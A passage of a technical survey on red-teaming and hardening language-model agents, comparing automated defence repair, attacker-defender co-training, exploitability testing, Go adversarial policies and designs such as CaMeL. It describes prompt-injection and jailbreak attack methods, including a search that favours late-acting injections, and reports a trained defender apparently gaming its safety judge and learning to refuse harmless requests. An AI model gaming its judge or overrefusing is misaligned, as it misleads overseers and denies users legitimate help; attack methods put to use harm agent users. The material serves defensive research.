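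MaMa's search suits the game better than the double oracle method in one respect. It ranks each design by its worst case, so it could find a design like D3 in the earlier three-design game, but it doesn't look for mixtures of designs.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that the same agent can behave differently on the same task even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. If all 25 designs were equally good and their measured totals varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest total would be about 0.6 too high on average. The published curves similarly exaggerate progress because they show the best score so far, which can't fall even when the new designs get worse.

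This bias is too small to explain safety improvements of 1.4 to 2.2 points. Most results from the targeted attacks and tool injections, which were run after the selection and scored differently, also indicate that the designs were safer. How safe they would be elsewhere is doubtful, because the same four simulated environments were used for both design and testing. Each test had three repetitions, and the personal assistant's notebook contains only three short chores. Many of the real systems that BAD-ACTS imitates were still under development in 2025, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025).

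Nöther's web page about MaMa describes its designs as ["safe by construction"]. That is too strong, because an approving agent is still a language model that another agent can fool, and all the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

### Repairing a defence after each failure

Most teams already have a system and want to fix it rather than search through whole designs. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the fixing with two agents whose model weights stay fixed. A "red" agent attacks the system, a "blue" agent reads the record of the attack and changes the defence, and the red agent attacks the new version.

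In their first experiment, the blue agent repaired a web application with ten known vulnerabilities. After five rounds, 90% of the attacks failed while the application kept working. A comparison system without a red agent stopped attacks by breaking the application in up to 60% of cases. RvB never did this, and it used 18% fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues credit the red agent's precise reports, which showed the blue agent what to repair. But with ten vulnerabilities, 90% is only nine cases, and a failed attack counts as a successful defence even if the red agent missed the vulnerability.

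The second experiment was harder for the defence. The blue agent wrote rules for a filter that blocks harmful requests, and the red agent looked for ways past it. By the fourth round the filter stopped 45% of attacks, up from none, and the average number of attempts before a breach rose from 1.5 to about 11. The filter rarely blocked harmless requests, and it continued to stop older attacks. The fourth round cost about \$4.

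The final filter blocked 99% of one public set of jailbreak prompts and all of another, but an attacker who searched against the same defence still got through more than half the time. RvB accounts for little of the 99%, since the filter already blocked 96% of that set before the first round.

In RvB, the two sides alternate moves as in a game, and each score in the filter experiment comes from a new attack on a defence that is already fixed. RvB takes little else from game theory. It calls the game non-zero-sum in one place and zero-sum in another, and it doesn't compute an equilibrium. It describes the outcome as a "practical equilibrium", but the 45% blocking rate mainly shows that the red agent was still winning.

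They also claim that the red agent's uncertainty about the defence can't increase from one round to the next, because each round provides information. This is true only on average. A red agent that is 90% sure it faces one defence, and then sees something nine times as likely under the only alternative, ends up 50% sure of each.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a method that improves the harness without a game between designer and adversary. The harness is the software that controls what a model sees and which of its proposed actions take effect. HARD runs an agent on a fixed set of training attacks and collects the failures. One model then chooses how to fix each failure. If the agent misjudged whom to trust, a second model revises the written policy that the agent reads. If a recognisable tool call caused the harm, the model adds a rule that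 blocks such calls before they run.

On new tasks, HARD reduced the success rate of all four kinds of attack tested. In the paper's table of results, for example, attacks using a poisoned memory succeeded 63.9% of the time against the undefended agent and 13.9% after HARD. The paper's text gives the second figure as 6.7%, and the table and text also differ on the other three kinds of attack, but HARD did better than three handcrafted defences on either set of figures.

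HARD's advantage nearly disappeared when an attacker revised its requests after seeing the agent's responses. These attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD and 30.1% against the best handcrafted defence, which appears to be a difference of three tasks out of 83. They may not have been a hard test, because they succeeded less often against the undefended agent than the fixed attacks did. HARD had a larger advantage when harmful aims were spread over several requests. Those attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time against HARD and 24.1% against the best handcrafted defence. Improving only the written policy lowered the attack success rate to 4.8%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that rules which catch the obvious cases leave fewer failures for the policy to learn from.

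The model that makes the repairs also matters. When GPT-5.5 made them, attacks through a poisoned memory succeeded 20.3% of the time, but the agent's score for completing the user's task during an attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. A designer who tested usefulness only without attacks would have missed this drop, because the agent still completed 94.9% of tasks in ordinary use. MaMa measures quality without attacks when it selects a design, so it could select one with the same flaw.

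The three methods differ mainly in where the attacks come from and how they choose what to keep:

| | MaMa | RvB | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's move | One change to a whole agent system | A patch or new filter rules | A revised policy or new rules for tool calls |
| Source of attacks | New search against each design | New search in each round | Fixed training set |
| Version kept | Best total in the archive | Latest | Latest |
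| Aim | Quality plus safety under the worst attacks found | Stop the attacks found without blocking normal use | Average safety and usefulness |

HARD optimises an average over a set of tasks, not a worst case. Its advantage is that a team can use it with records of real incidents instead of an attacking model.

*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) combines repair with a search for attacks. It first improves harnesses on a fixed set of tests, rejecting any that gain safety by completing fewer tasks. It then searches for attacks that expose the remaining weaknesses of the strongest harnesses, checks these attacks, adds them to the tests, and resumes improving the harnesses. Later harnesses must therefore also withstand the earlier attacks, which neither MaMa nor RvB requires.

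## Training the attacker and the agent together

MaMa, RvB and HARD do not change the models' weights. A designer who can change them can also train the agent system's model against an attacker that trains at the same time. The attacker keeps looking for remaining weaknesses, and the defending model keeps learning to fix them. Researchers first developed this co-training for chat models, then extended it to agents that use tools.

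### One round of training

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, three methods for chat models, repeat the same loop:

1. The program draws a harmful or harmless request from a dataset.
2. The attacker rewrites the request so that the defender will misjudge it.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies.
4. A judge model scores the reply or compares it with another one.
5. The program adjusts the attacker towards rewrites that worked and the defender towards replies that the judge preferred.

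MAGIC adjusts its models by comparing the rewards within a group. The defender writes $G$ replies to the same prompt, and the reply with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies earn 2, 2, −2 and −2, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four earn −2, their advantages are all 0, so the defender learns nothing from this prompt even though it failed every time.

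AdvGame uses no scores. Its attacker writes two versions of each request, and its defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two versions by those better replies, so an attack gains little from a single unlucky reply. Let $y_w$ be the winning reply to prompt $x$, $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version. The defender's loss is

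$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than its starting version did. The number $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that version.

### Design choices

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
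|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, playing both roles | Two | Two |
| Updates | Both roles in each step | Both models in each step | Several steps for one model, then for the other |
| Judge | Classifier that labels each reply | Model that compares two results | Classifier that labels each reply |
| Attacker's payoff | Negative of the defender's | Defender's rewards, swapped between harmful and harmless requests | Negative of the defender's |

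Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam needs no more memory than training a defender alone, although training takes 44% to 48% longer because the model also has to write the attacks. But the two roles have opposing goals, and training for both changes the same weights. Liu and colleagues found that they had to normalise the rewards separately for each role before a single model could learn both. Paulus and colleagues also object that a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender.

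Separate models avoid this conflict, but a safety-trained model may refuse to attack. In their experiments on Llama, Paulus and colleagues used a version of the model without its safeguards as the attacker. Wen and colleagues first trained MAGIC's attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

None of the three studies changes only the number of models. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam also uses numerical scores. It gave harmful answers to 14.9% of HarmBench's adversarial requests, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3% and 41.1%. Two models are probably the better choice for a team with enough memory for them, although the swapped payoffs may explain part of the difference.

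MAGIC updates one model at a time, so each learns against a fixed opponent. However, a defender that trains too long against a fixed attacker may learn to defend only against that attacker, as in Balcan and colleagues' experiments with repeated retraining. AdvGame updates both models in every step, so each trains against an up-to-date opponent, but simultaneous updates can make the models cycle around the solution instead of converging to it.

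To keep training stable, AdvGame generates the prompts and replies with a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. They suggest that a model generating its own training data overfits to its most recent changes.

Numerical scores let the designer specify how much worse one failure is than another. Comparing two replies is easier for the judge, and switching AdvGame from comparisons to a separate score for each reply roughly tripled its harmful answers on HarmBench. But in a comparison the judge must pick one reply as better, so when both are harmful, training still makes one of them more likely.

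A designer also has to decide whether to keep old opponents, as the double oracle method does. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that use tools. It measured safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails. Safe completion was 51.7% with only the latest opponents, 52.2% or 52.7% when past opponents were kept for one player, depending on which player, and 54.1% when they were kept for both. Each version was trained only once, so the order of the middle two results means little. Keeping old opponents seems to help a little, but it leaves less training time for the newest attacks.

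### Results for chat models

Paulus and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5-7B with versions trained with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. PAIR, TAP and GCG are attacks that adapt to the model under test. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts and need only the model's replies. GCG needs the model's weights and usually produces unreadable text.

| | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
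| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Attack success, TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of answers) | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
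| Arena-Hard (quality of answers) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame is much safer against readable attacks, and its drawbacks on this model are small. It refuses about one in eighteen of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which the original model always answered, and it loses about two points on AlpacaEval 2 but gains almost six on Arena-Hard. Self-RedTeam does better on only one of the five safety tests in the table, GCG, and only slightly. This fits AdvGame's training, because its attacker writes readable text and GCG's attacks are unreadable. Paulus and colleagues did not aim to defend against unreadable attacks, and suggest catching them with filters that detect improbable text.

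AdvGame caused a larger drop in answers to harmless requests on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 25.0% to 7.4%. The Self-RedTeam model answered 72.8% of the harmless requests in the same comparison, but Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Self-RedTeam Llama model. Paulus and colleagues may not have reproduced Self-RedTeam accurately, or the two evaluations may differ in what they count as an answer.

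Liu and colleagues' own results also show that training made Qwen safer with little loss of usefulness. For Qwen2.5-14B, harmful answers to HarmBench's adversarial requests fell from 13.1% to 6.4%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 36.9 to 38.1. Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score, however, fell from 24.7 to 21.4.

MAGIC lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on the same part of HarmBench from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the model still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. AdvGame's rate was 4.7%, but this doesn't show that MAGIC is weaker, because the two papers evaluate models differently. The Self-RedTeam model that Liu and colleagues released scores 16.8% in the AdvGame paper and 23.7% in the MAGIC paper, a larger gap than the one between MAGIC and AdvGame.

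Wen and colleagues also tested MAGIC against attacks not used in its training, with GPT-4o as the judge. Compared with the original model, success rates fell from 63.8% to 35.6% for TAP, from 43.9% to 11.3% for GCG, and from 75.0% to 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming, which tries ten strategies per request, still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%. MAGIC is more robust than the original model, but an attacker with time to try many strategies will usually still succeed.

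### Agents that use tools

When the defender is an agent, its move is a whole run of tool calls, and the attacker's text may reach it partway through. ARLAS, a 2025 method, trained an attacker to plant instructions in what a web agent reads while carrying out a given task. It trained the agent at the same time, against earlier attackers as well as the current one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSafeEvo* that ARLAS's attacker could refine its injections but couldn't create new tasks.

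In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the data they return. This is more access than a real outsider would have, but it lets one attacker practise six types of attack, from indirect prompt injection to misinformation. The attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3-8B. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to text inside a tool result, though the attacker knows the user's instruction and the available tools. This attacker is a search program that uses a language model to write candidate attacks, not a trained model. CoER's attacker can write text at several points in one run and sees the agent's visible actions before each new attempt, but it can't see the agent's private instructions or reasoning.

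The three methods reward the defender as follows. CoDeL scores individual steps, so its "task done" means a step that advances the task, and its "task not done" means a wasted step.

| Outcome | CoDeL | AgentSafeEvo | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task done | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attack fails, task not done | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds, task done | −6.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Attack succeeds, task not done | −10.5 | −2 | −1 |

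These numbers imply very different attitudes to risk, though both accept too much of it for an agent with access to a bank account. Suppose the agent can either stop, which is safe but leaves the task undone, or carry on, which completes the task but lets the attack succeed with probability $p$. Under CoER's payoffs, carrying on is worth $1 - 2p$, which is better than stopping when $p$ is below 60%. Under AgentSafeEvo's payoffs, carrying on is better at any $p$ below 100%, because finishing the task makes up for a successful attack.

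CoDeL's payoffs put the limit at 37%, but its training weakens that limit because the program standardises the safety and progress rewards separately before adding them. If every reply in a group either refuses the attack or carries it out, the standardised safety rewards are the same whether the penalty for a successful attack is 8 points or 80.

The attackers' payoffs differ too. AgentSafeEvo's attacker gets the negative of the defender's average reward over several runs of the same task. CoER's attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a valid but unsuccessful one, whether or not the agent finishes the user's task, so its game is general-sum.

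AgentSafeEvo's zero-sum payoff has a weakness when the attacker writes the whole task. An impossible task makes every run fail, so it pays the attacker well, but all the defender's advantages are then zero and it learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the rewards on task $i$ and $\bar\sigma$ its average over the tasks from the same starting point, the weight is

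$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar\sigma}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar\sigma|}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so tasks that the defender passes only sometimes count most for both players. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers unsafe actions in many simulated settings, this weighting lowered attack success from 22.9% to 17.8%.

CoDeL's search uses the defender's failures differently. It measures how many steps pass between the moment the agent reads the injected text and the moment it first departs from the user's task, and it prefers attacks that take effect late. For each branch $v$ of the search, let $n_v$ be the number of attempts, $s_v$ the number of successes and $\ell_v$ the average delay of the successes on a scale from 0 to 1. If $n_u$ is the number of attempts at the parent branch, the search follows the branch with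 the highest value of

$$\frac{s_v}{n_v}\,\ell_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_u}{n_v}}.$$

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets how strongly. Against a defender that never changed, the search raised its success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%. Without the preference for late effects, it reached 51.0%.

All three evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, CoDeL lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 63.2% to 77.9% without attacks and from 43.2% to 83.1% under attack. A higher completion rate under attack than without one would normally suggest a weak attack, although the two figures may cover different tasks. AgentSafeEvo lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 22.2% to 6.2% and raised the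 share of tasks completed under attack from 53.6% to 66.5%.

CoER's test combined four AgentDojo settings with three from a related benchmark, AgentDyn, and used an attacker that adapts within each run. Attack success fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and safe completion rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The game alone reduced attack success only to 25.8%. The rest of the drop came after the game, when Zhang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate stronger models that had completed tasks safely under attack. This training used attacks from the game's attackers and started from the game's defender, and both helped in experiments that kept the amount of training equal.

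Tests on attacks not used in training are less complete. Yang and colleagues ran CoDeL on AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence under test. Attack success was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best of the three rival defences. Both sets build on AgentDojo, so the kind of task was familiar even though the attacks were new. AgentSafeEvo's tests are broader. On AgentHarm, where the user asks the agent to do harm, its harm score fell from 50.4 to 6.5, and on MCP Security Bench, which includes misleading tool descriptions, attack success fell from 60.4% to 31.3%. Zhang and colleagues report that CoER also resisted attacks better on the outside benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentLAB.

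### How much the moving opponent adds

A trained defender may be safer simply because it has practised on difficult examples. To find out what the game adds, researchers also trained defenders against attacks that didn't adapt.

Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame that rewarded the attacker only for writing in the correct format, so it kept writing new prompts throughout training but didn't learn which ones worked. Compared with training against an attacker that learned, harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks. A designer testing only on HarmBench would have missed most of this difference, because harmful answers there rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%. Usefulness was about the same.

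The other studies made similar comparisons. The figures below are rates of harmful answers or successful attacks, and each row uses its own test and model.

| Method and test | Original | Attacks that don't adapt | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Self-RedTeam, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| MAGIC, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
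| AgentSafeEvo without task weights, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| CoDeL, AgentDojo | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| CoER before imitation training, adaptive attacks | 41.3% | 31.0% | 25.8% |

In five of the six rows, training against fixed attacks accounts for roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the improvement. Co-training then removes between a sixth and a little over half of the remaining harmful answers or successful attacks. This is worthwhile, but a team that lacks the resources for co-training would get most of the benefit from training against a good fixed attacker.

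Some of the comparisons isolate the benefit of an attacker that learns better than others. For comparison, AdvGame, MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo used an attacker that kept writing new attacks without learning. Self-RedTeam, CoDeL and CoER used stored attacks or templates, so their last column also includes the benefit of fresh attacks.

MAGIC is the exception. Attacks on its defender succeeded less often when the attacker stayed fixed than when the two were trained together, but the defender was also less useful. With a fixed attacker, it answered 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest and scored 23.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 94.5% and 33.2 after co-training. In that experiment, co-training made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but somewhat less safe.

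AgentSafeEvo's agent also became better at ordinary tasks. On ToolHop, which requires using several tools in sequence, its accuracy rose from 21.8% to 39.4% with a fixed attacker and to 48.0% with the full method. Part of the apparent gain from adversarial training may therefore come from ordinary practice with tools.

### Signs of trouble in the training logs

A falling attack success rate is hard to interpret during co-training, because the defender may be improving or the attacker may be getting worse. CoDeL's rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When Yang and colleagues trained against a fixed set of attacks instead, the rate fell faster and reached zero, but the resulting agent was less safe on the benchmark. Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by the defender's reward has the same problem, since that reward is also high when the attacker is temporarily weak.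 Zhang and colleagues selected CoER's defender this way before the imitation training.

A better check is to save both players at several stages and test every attacker against every defender. The following success rates are invented:

| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 60% | 15% | 55% |
| Middle attacker | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| Late attacker | 50% | 60% | 20% |

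An ordinary log records only how each attacker does against the defender from the same round (the diagonal), where attack success falls from 60% to 40% to 20%. But the early attacker succeeds against the late defender 55% of the time, because the defender has lost its resistance to that attacker. CoDeL's search could be slow to find this weakness because it keeps its old statistics, so it rarely returns to a branch that has failed many times, even if the defender has since become vulnerable there again.

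Wang and colleagues ran this test on AgentSafeEvo with 100 starting points held out from training. Later versions of the agent and the attacker each did better against every version of the other, so there was no sign of forgetting. The final attacker, the strongest in the experiment, succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original agent and still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final one. Training also made the attacker more successful against models it hadn't trained on, with its success rate against GPT-5 rising from 12.3% to 22.5%.

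Attacks can lose variety while their success rate stays high. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, whatever the original request. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Variety alone is a weak measure because an attacker can produce many different prompts that all fail, so a designer should log both variety and success against saved defenders.

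The same attacker also drifted from its task, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless. Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker for doing this, and in AdvGame an unfaithful rewrite never wins against a faithful one. MAGIC's refusal reward depends on whether the original request was harmful, even if the rewrite is not. So when the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless question, it gets a higher reward if the defender answers than if the defender refuses, and the defender learns to refuse harmless questions.

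Rising refusals are easy to miss because they make the safety figures look better. When Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain requests with no attacker, it answered 99.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest but 49.6% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which sound more suspicious. Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests when it trained without private reasoning before each reply, and 93.6% with the full method. A designer should separately track how often the agent answers harmless requests, including ones that resemble attacks.

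The hardest failure to detect is a defender that has learned to satisfy the judge. According to Qwen3Guard, the classifier used to train MAGIC, the model gave harmful answers to 25.0% of HarmBench's plain requests before training and 1.9% afterwards. In a separate test on what appear to be the same requests, GPT-4o rated 25.6% of the answers harmful before training and 13.4% afterwards. The two judges' ratings were close before training and far apart afterwards, as one would expect if the defender had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. But Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. The safety classifiers may miss the same harmful answers, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. In either case, a designer who relied on the training judge would have thought MAGIC's model about seven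 times safer than GPT-4o's ratings suggest.

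## Testing and proving the worst case

The attacks that shaped a design are a poor measure of its worst case, because the designer has already fixed the weaknesses they exposed. A team can approach the true worst case from two sides. Any attack that someone finds shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and any proof that covers the whole attack set shows that it is no worse than some level. If $L$ is a payoff that the designer has proved the system will always reach, and $a'$ is any attack that a tester has found, then

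$$L \ \le\ \min_{a\in A} u(d,a)\ \le\ u(d,a').$$

Suppose the travel planner's payment tool refuses to spend more than \$500 in a run, and the most damaging attack found so far makes the planner waste \$120. The worst loss through that tool is then between \$120 and \$500. More testing may raise the lower figure, but even a thousand failed attacks won't reduce the upper one. The designer can reduce it only by changing the tool or proving something stronger about it.

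Testing is also uncertain because results vary between runs. If an attack succeeds in 6 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

### Exploitability

In symbols, the exploitability of a design $d$ is

$$E(d) = V - \min_{a \in A} u(d,a).$$

Here $V$ is the maximin value. Any attack gives a lower bound on $E(d)$, since a best response would do at least as much damage. Nobody knows $V$ for an agent system, because finding it would mean solving the game. A team can still compare two designs, since $V$ cancels when one exploitability is subtracted from the other. But the team can only estimate each exploitability, and one design may look better just because the search missed the strongest attacks on it.

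Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimated exploitability in board and card games by fixing one player's strategy and training a program to beat it. Fixing the strategy turns the game into a learning problem for a single player. In two small games where a computer can find the exact best response, the trained attackers won between 86% and almost 100% of what that response would have won.

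Playing against a strong opponent is no substitute for this. In one of those games, a small version of poker, a program close to the Nash equilibrium won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak player. An equilibrium strategy protects its player but isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

Every search for attacks also misses some. In a much larger poker game, the trained attacker won 99% of the possible amount from a player that acts at random, while an older search method with built-in poker knowledge won 65%. Against a player that always calls, the trained attacker won 69% and the older method won 99%. A tester should therefore run several kinds of attacker and keep the result that is worst for the system being tested.

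In chess, the trained attacker beat an early version of a program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker never found a first weakness in those versions, so it had no wins to learn from. A success rate of zero can therefore mean that the attacker failed to learn, not that the program has no weaknesses.

They also point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The strong program is harder to learn to beat, so a test should report the attacker's effort as well as its success.

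### How to run the test

For an agent system, the procedure looks like this:

1. Freeze the system, including the model version, prompts, permissions, filters and links. Nobody patches anything until the test is over.
2. Write down what the attacker can reach, what it knows about the defence and what it sees after each attempt.
3. Build a new attacker that had no part in the design. MaMa's transfer tests did this with other attacking models and other kinds of attack.
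4. Raise the attacker's budget until its success levels off, then repeat from different starting points and with different methods, including human testers.
5. Rerun the best attacks several times to check that they weren't just lucky.
6. Report the whole curve of success against budget, together with the access and the number of attempts.

The third step can change the result considerably. When Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's Qwen defender against the attacker it was trained with, attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time, less than half the rate of GCG, an attack not used in training. However, PAIR and TAP, also not used in training, did slightly worse than the training attacker, so a new attacker isn't necessarily stronger.

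It also helps to record what stopped each failed attack. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, notes that the attack success rate doesn't show whether the model recognised an attack or the surrounding software blocked it. The distinction matters because rewording an attack may get it past the model, while a software block may hold for any wording.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

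The best evidence on how much a new attacker can find comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained opponents solely to beat it. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves without looking ahead. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

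The researchers then added a fixed rule to KataGo that blocked this attack, and trained a new attacker against the patched program. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo had enough search to be superhuman. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

These attackers lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudges. A team that tested KataGo only against the strongest available players would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

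KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a Go program that used a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defence. More search makes a Go program stronger, and about 64 search steps per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

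| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
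| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's training compute to reach an 81% win rate. Most of the successful attacks were variations on one strategy. Human players easily learn to handle it, but KataGo had learned to stop only the versions it saw in training.

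The separately trained attacker also shows why a single figure isn't enough. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, and by then it had stopped improving with training. A tester with only this attacker might have concluded that 4,096 steps made KataGo nearly safe. But the attacker from the last round won ten times as often as this one did at 4,096 steps, even though KataGo was using sixteen times as much search.

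Levelling off can therefore mean that the attacker is stuck. Three of the attackers in the nine rounds did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, which made those versions look robust, but the final attacker beat all of those versions.

### What carries over to language agents

The win rates from Go don't carry over to agent systems. The Go attackers could practise against a private copy for as long as they liked, whereas the operator of an agent system can limit attempts, close suspicious accounts and change the defence while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest changing the defence in this way for Go as well. An agent system can also have fixed limits on what its tools do, which have no equivalent in a Go program.

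In other ways, Go should be easier to defend. It has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, a clear winner and no harmless requests that the defender might wrongly refuse, whereas an agent reads free text from strangers. If superhuman strength and nine rounds of adversarial training didn't fix a known weakness in Go, a designer shouldn't expect a more capable model or a few rounds of retraining to fix one in a travel planner.

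In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported success rates near zero.

### A detector trained by minimax

*DataSentinel* (2025) applies the minimax formula to a detector for prompt injection. It builds on known-answer detection, which gives a language model a simple task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word. The text to be checked follows the task. If the model fails to give the answer, the text has probably diverted it, so the system treats the text as an injection.

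Training alternates between an inner problem, searching for injections that the current detector misses, as in adversarial training, and an outer problem, adjusting the detector's weights to catch them. In tests with nine existing attacks and six language models, the detector almost never flagged clean text. It missed almost no injections from several attacks and at most 7% from the others. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of injections from optimisation-based attacks and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean text in some tasks.

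These are good results for a filter, but they don't amount to a guarantee, despite the minimax objective. Training solves the inner problem only approximately, so the 7% applies to the attacks tested and isn't an upper bound for all attacks. *DataSentinel* also remained effective against three adaptive attacks only when the injected task differed from the user's task.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a safeguard which works only with some probability can't provide a strong guarantee, because a patient attacker will eventually find a way past it. It calls building guaranteed security from such safeguards a hard, unsolved problem. The alternative is to limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

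### CaMeL: a plan that planted text cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It splits the work between two models, as Simon Willison had proposed in 2023, and adds a program that tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts, which work together as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order.
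2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It stores the tools' results as variables, and the planning model never reads them.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it can check these labels against a security policy.

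Suppose a user asks the travel planner to pay a hotel's invoice and send the hotel's address to Anna. The program reads the invoice and has the quarantined model extract the amount, account number and address. It then makes one payment and sends one message. Text hidden in the invoice can't trigger an extra message to a stranger, because the program has no step that sends one.

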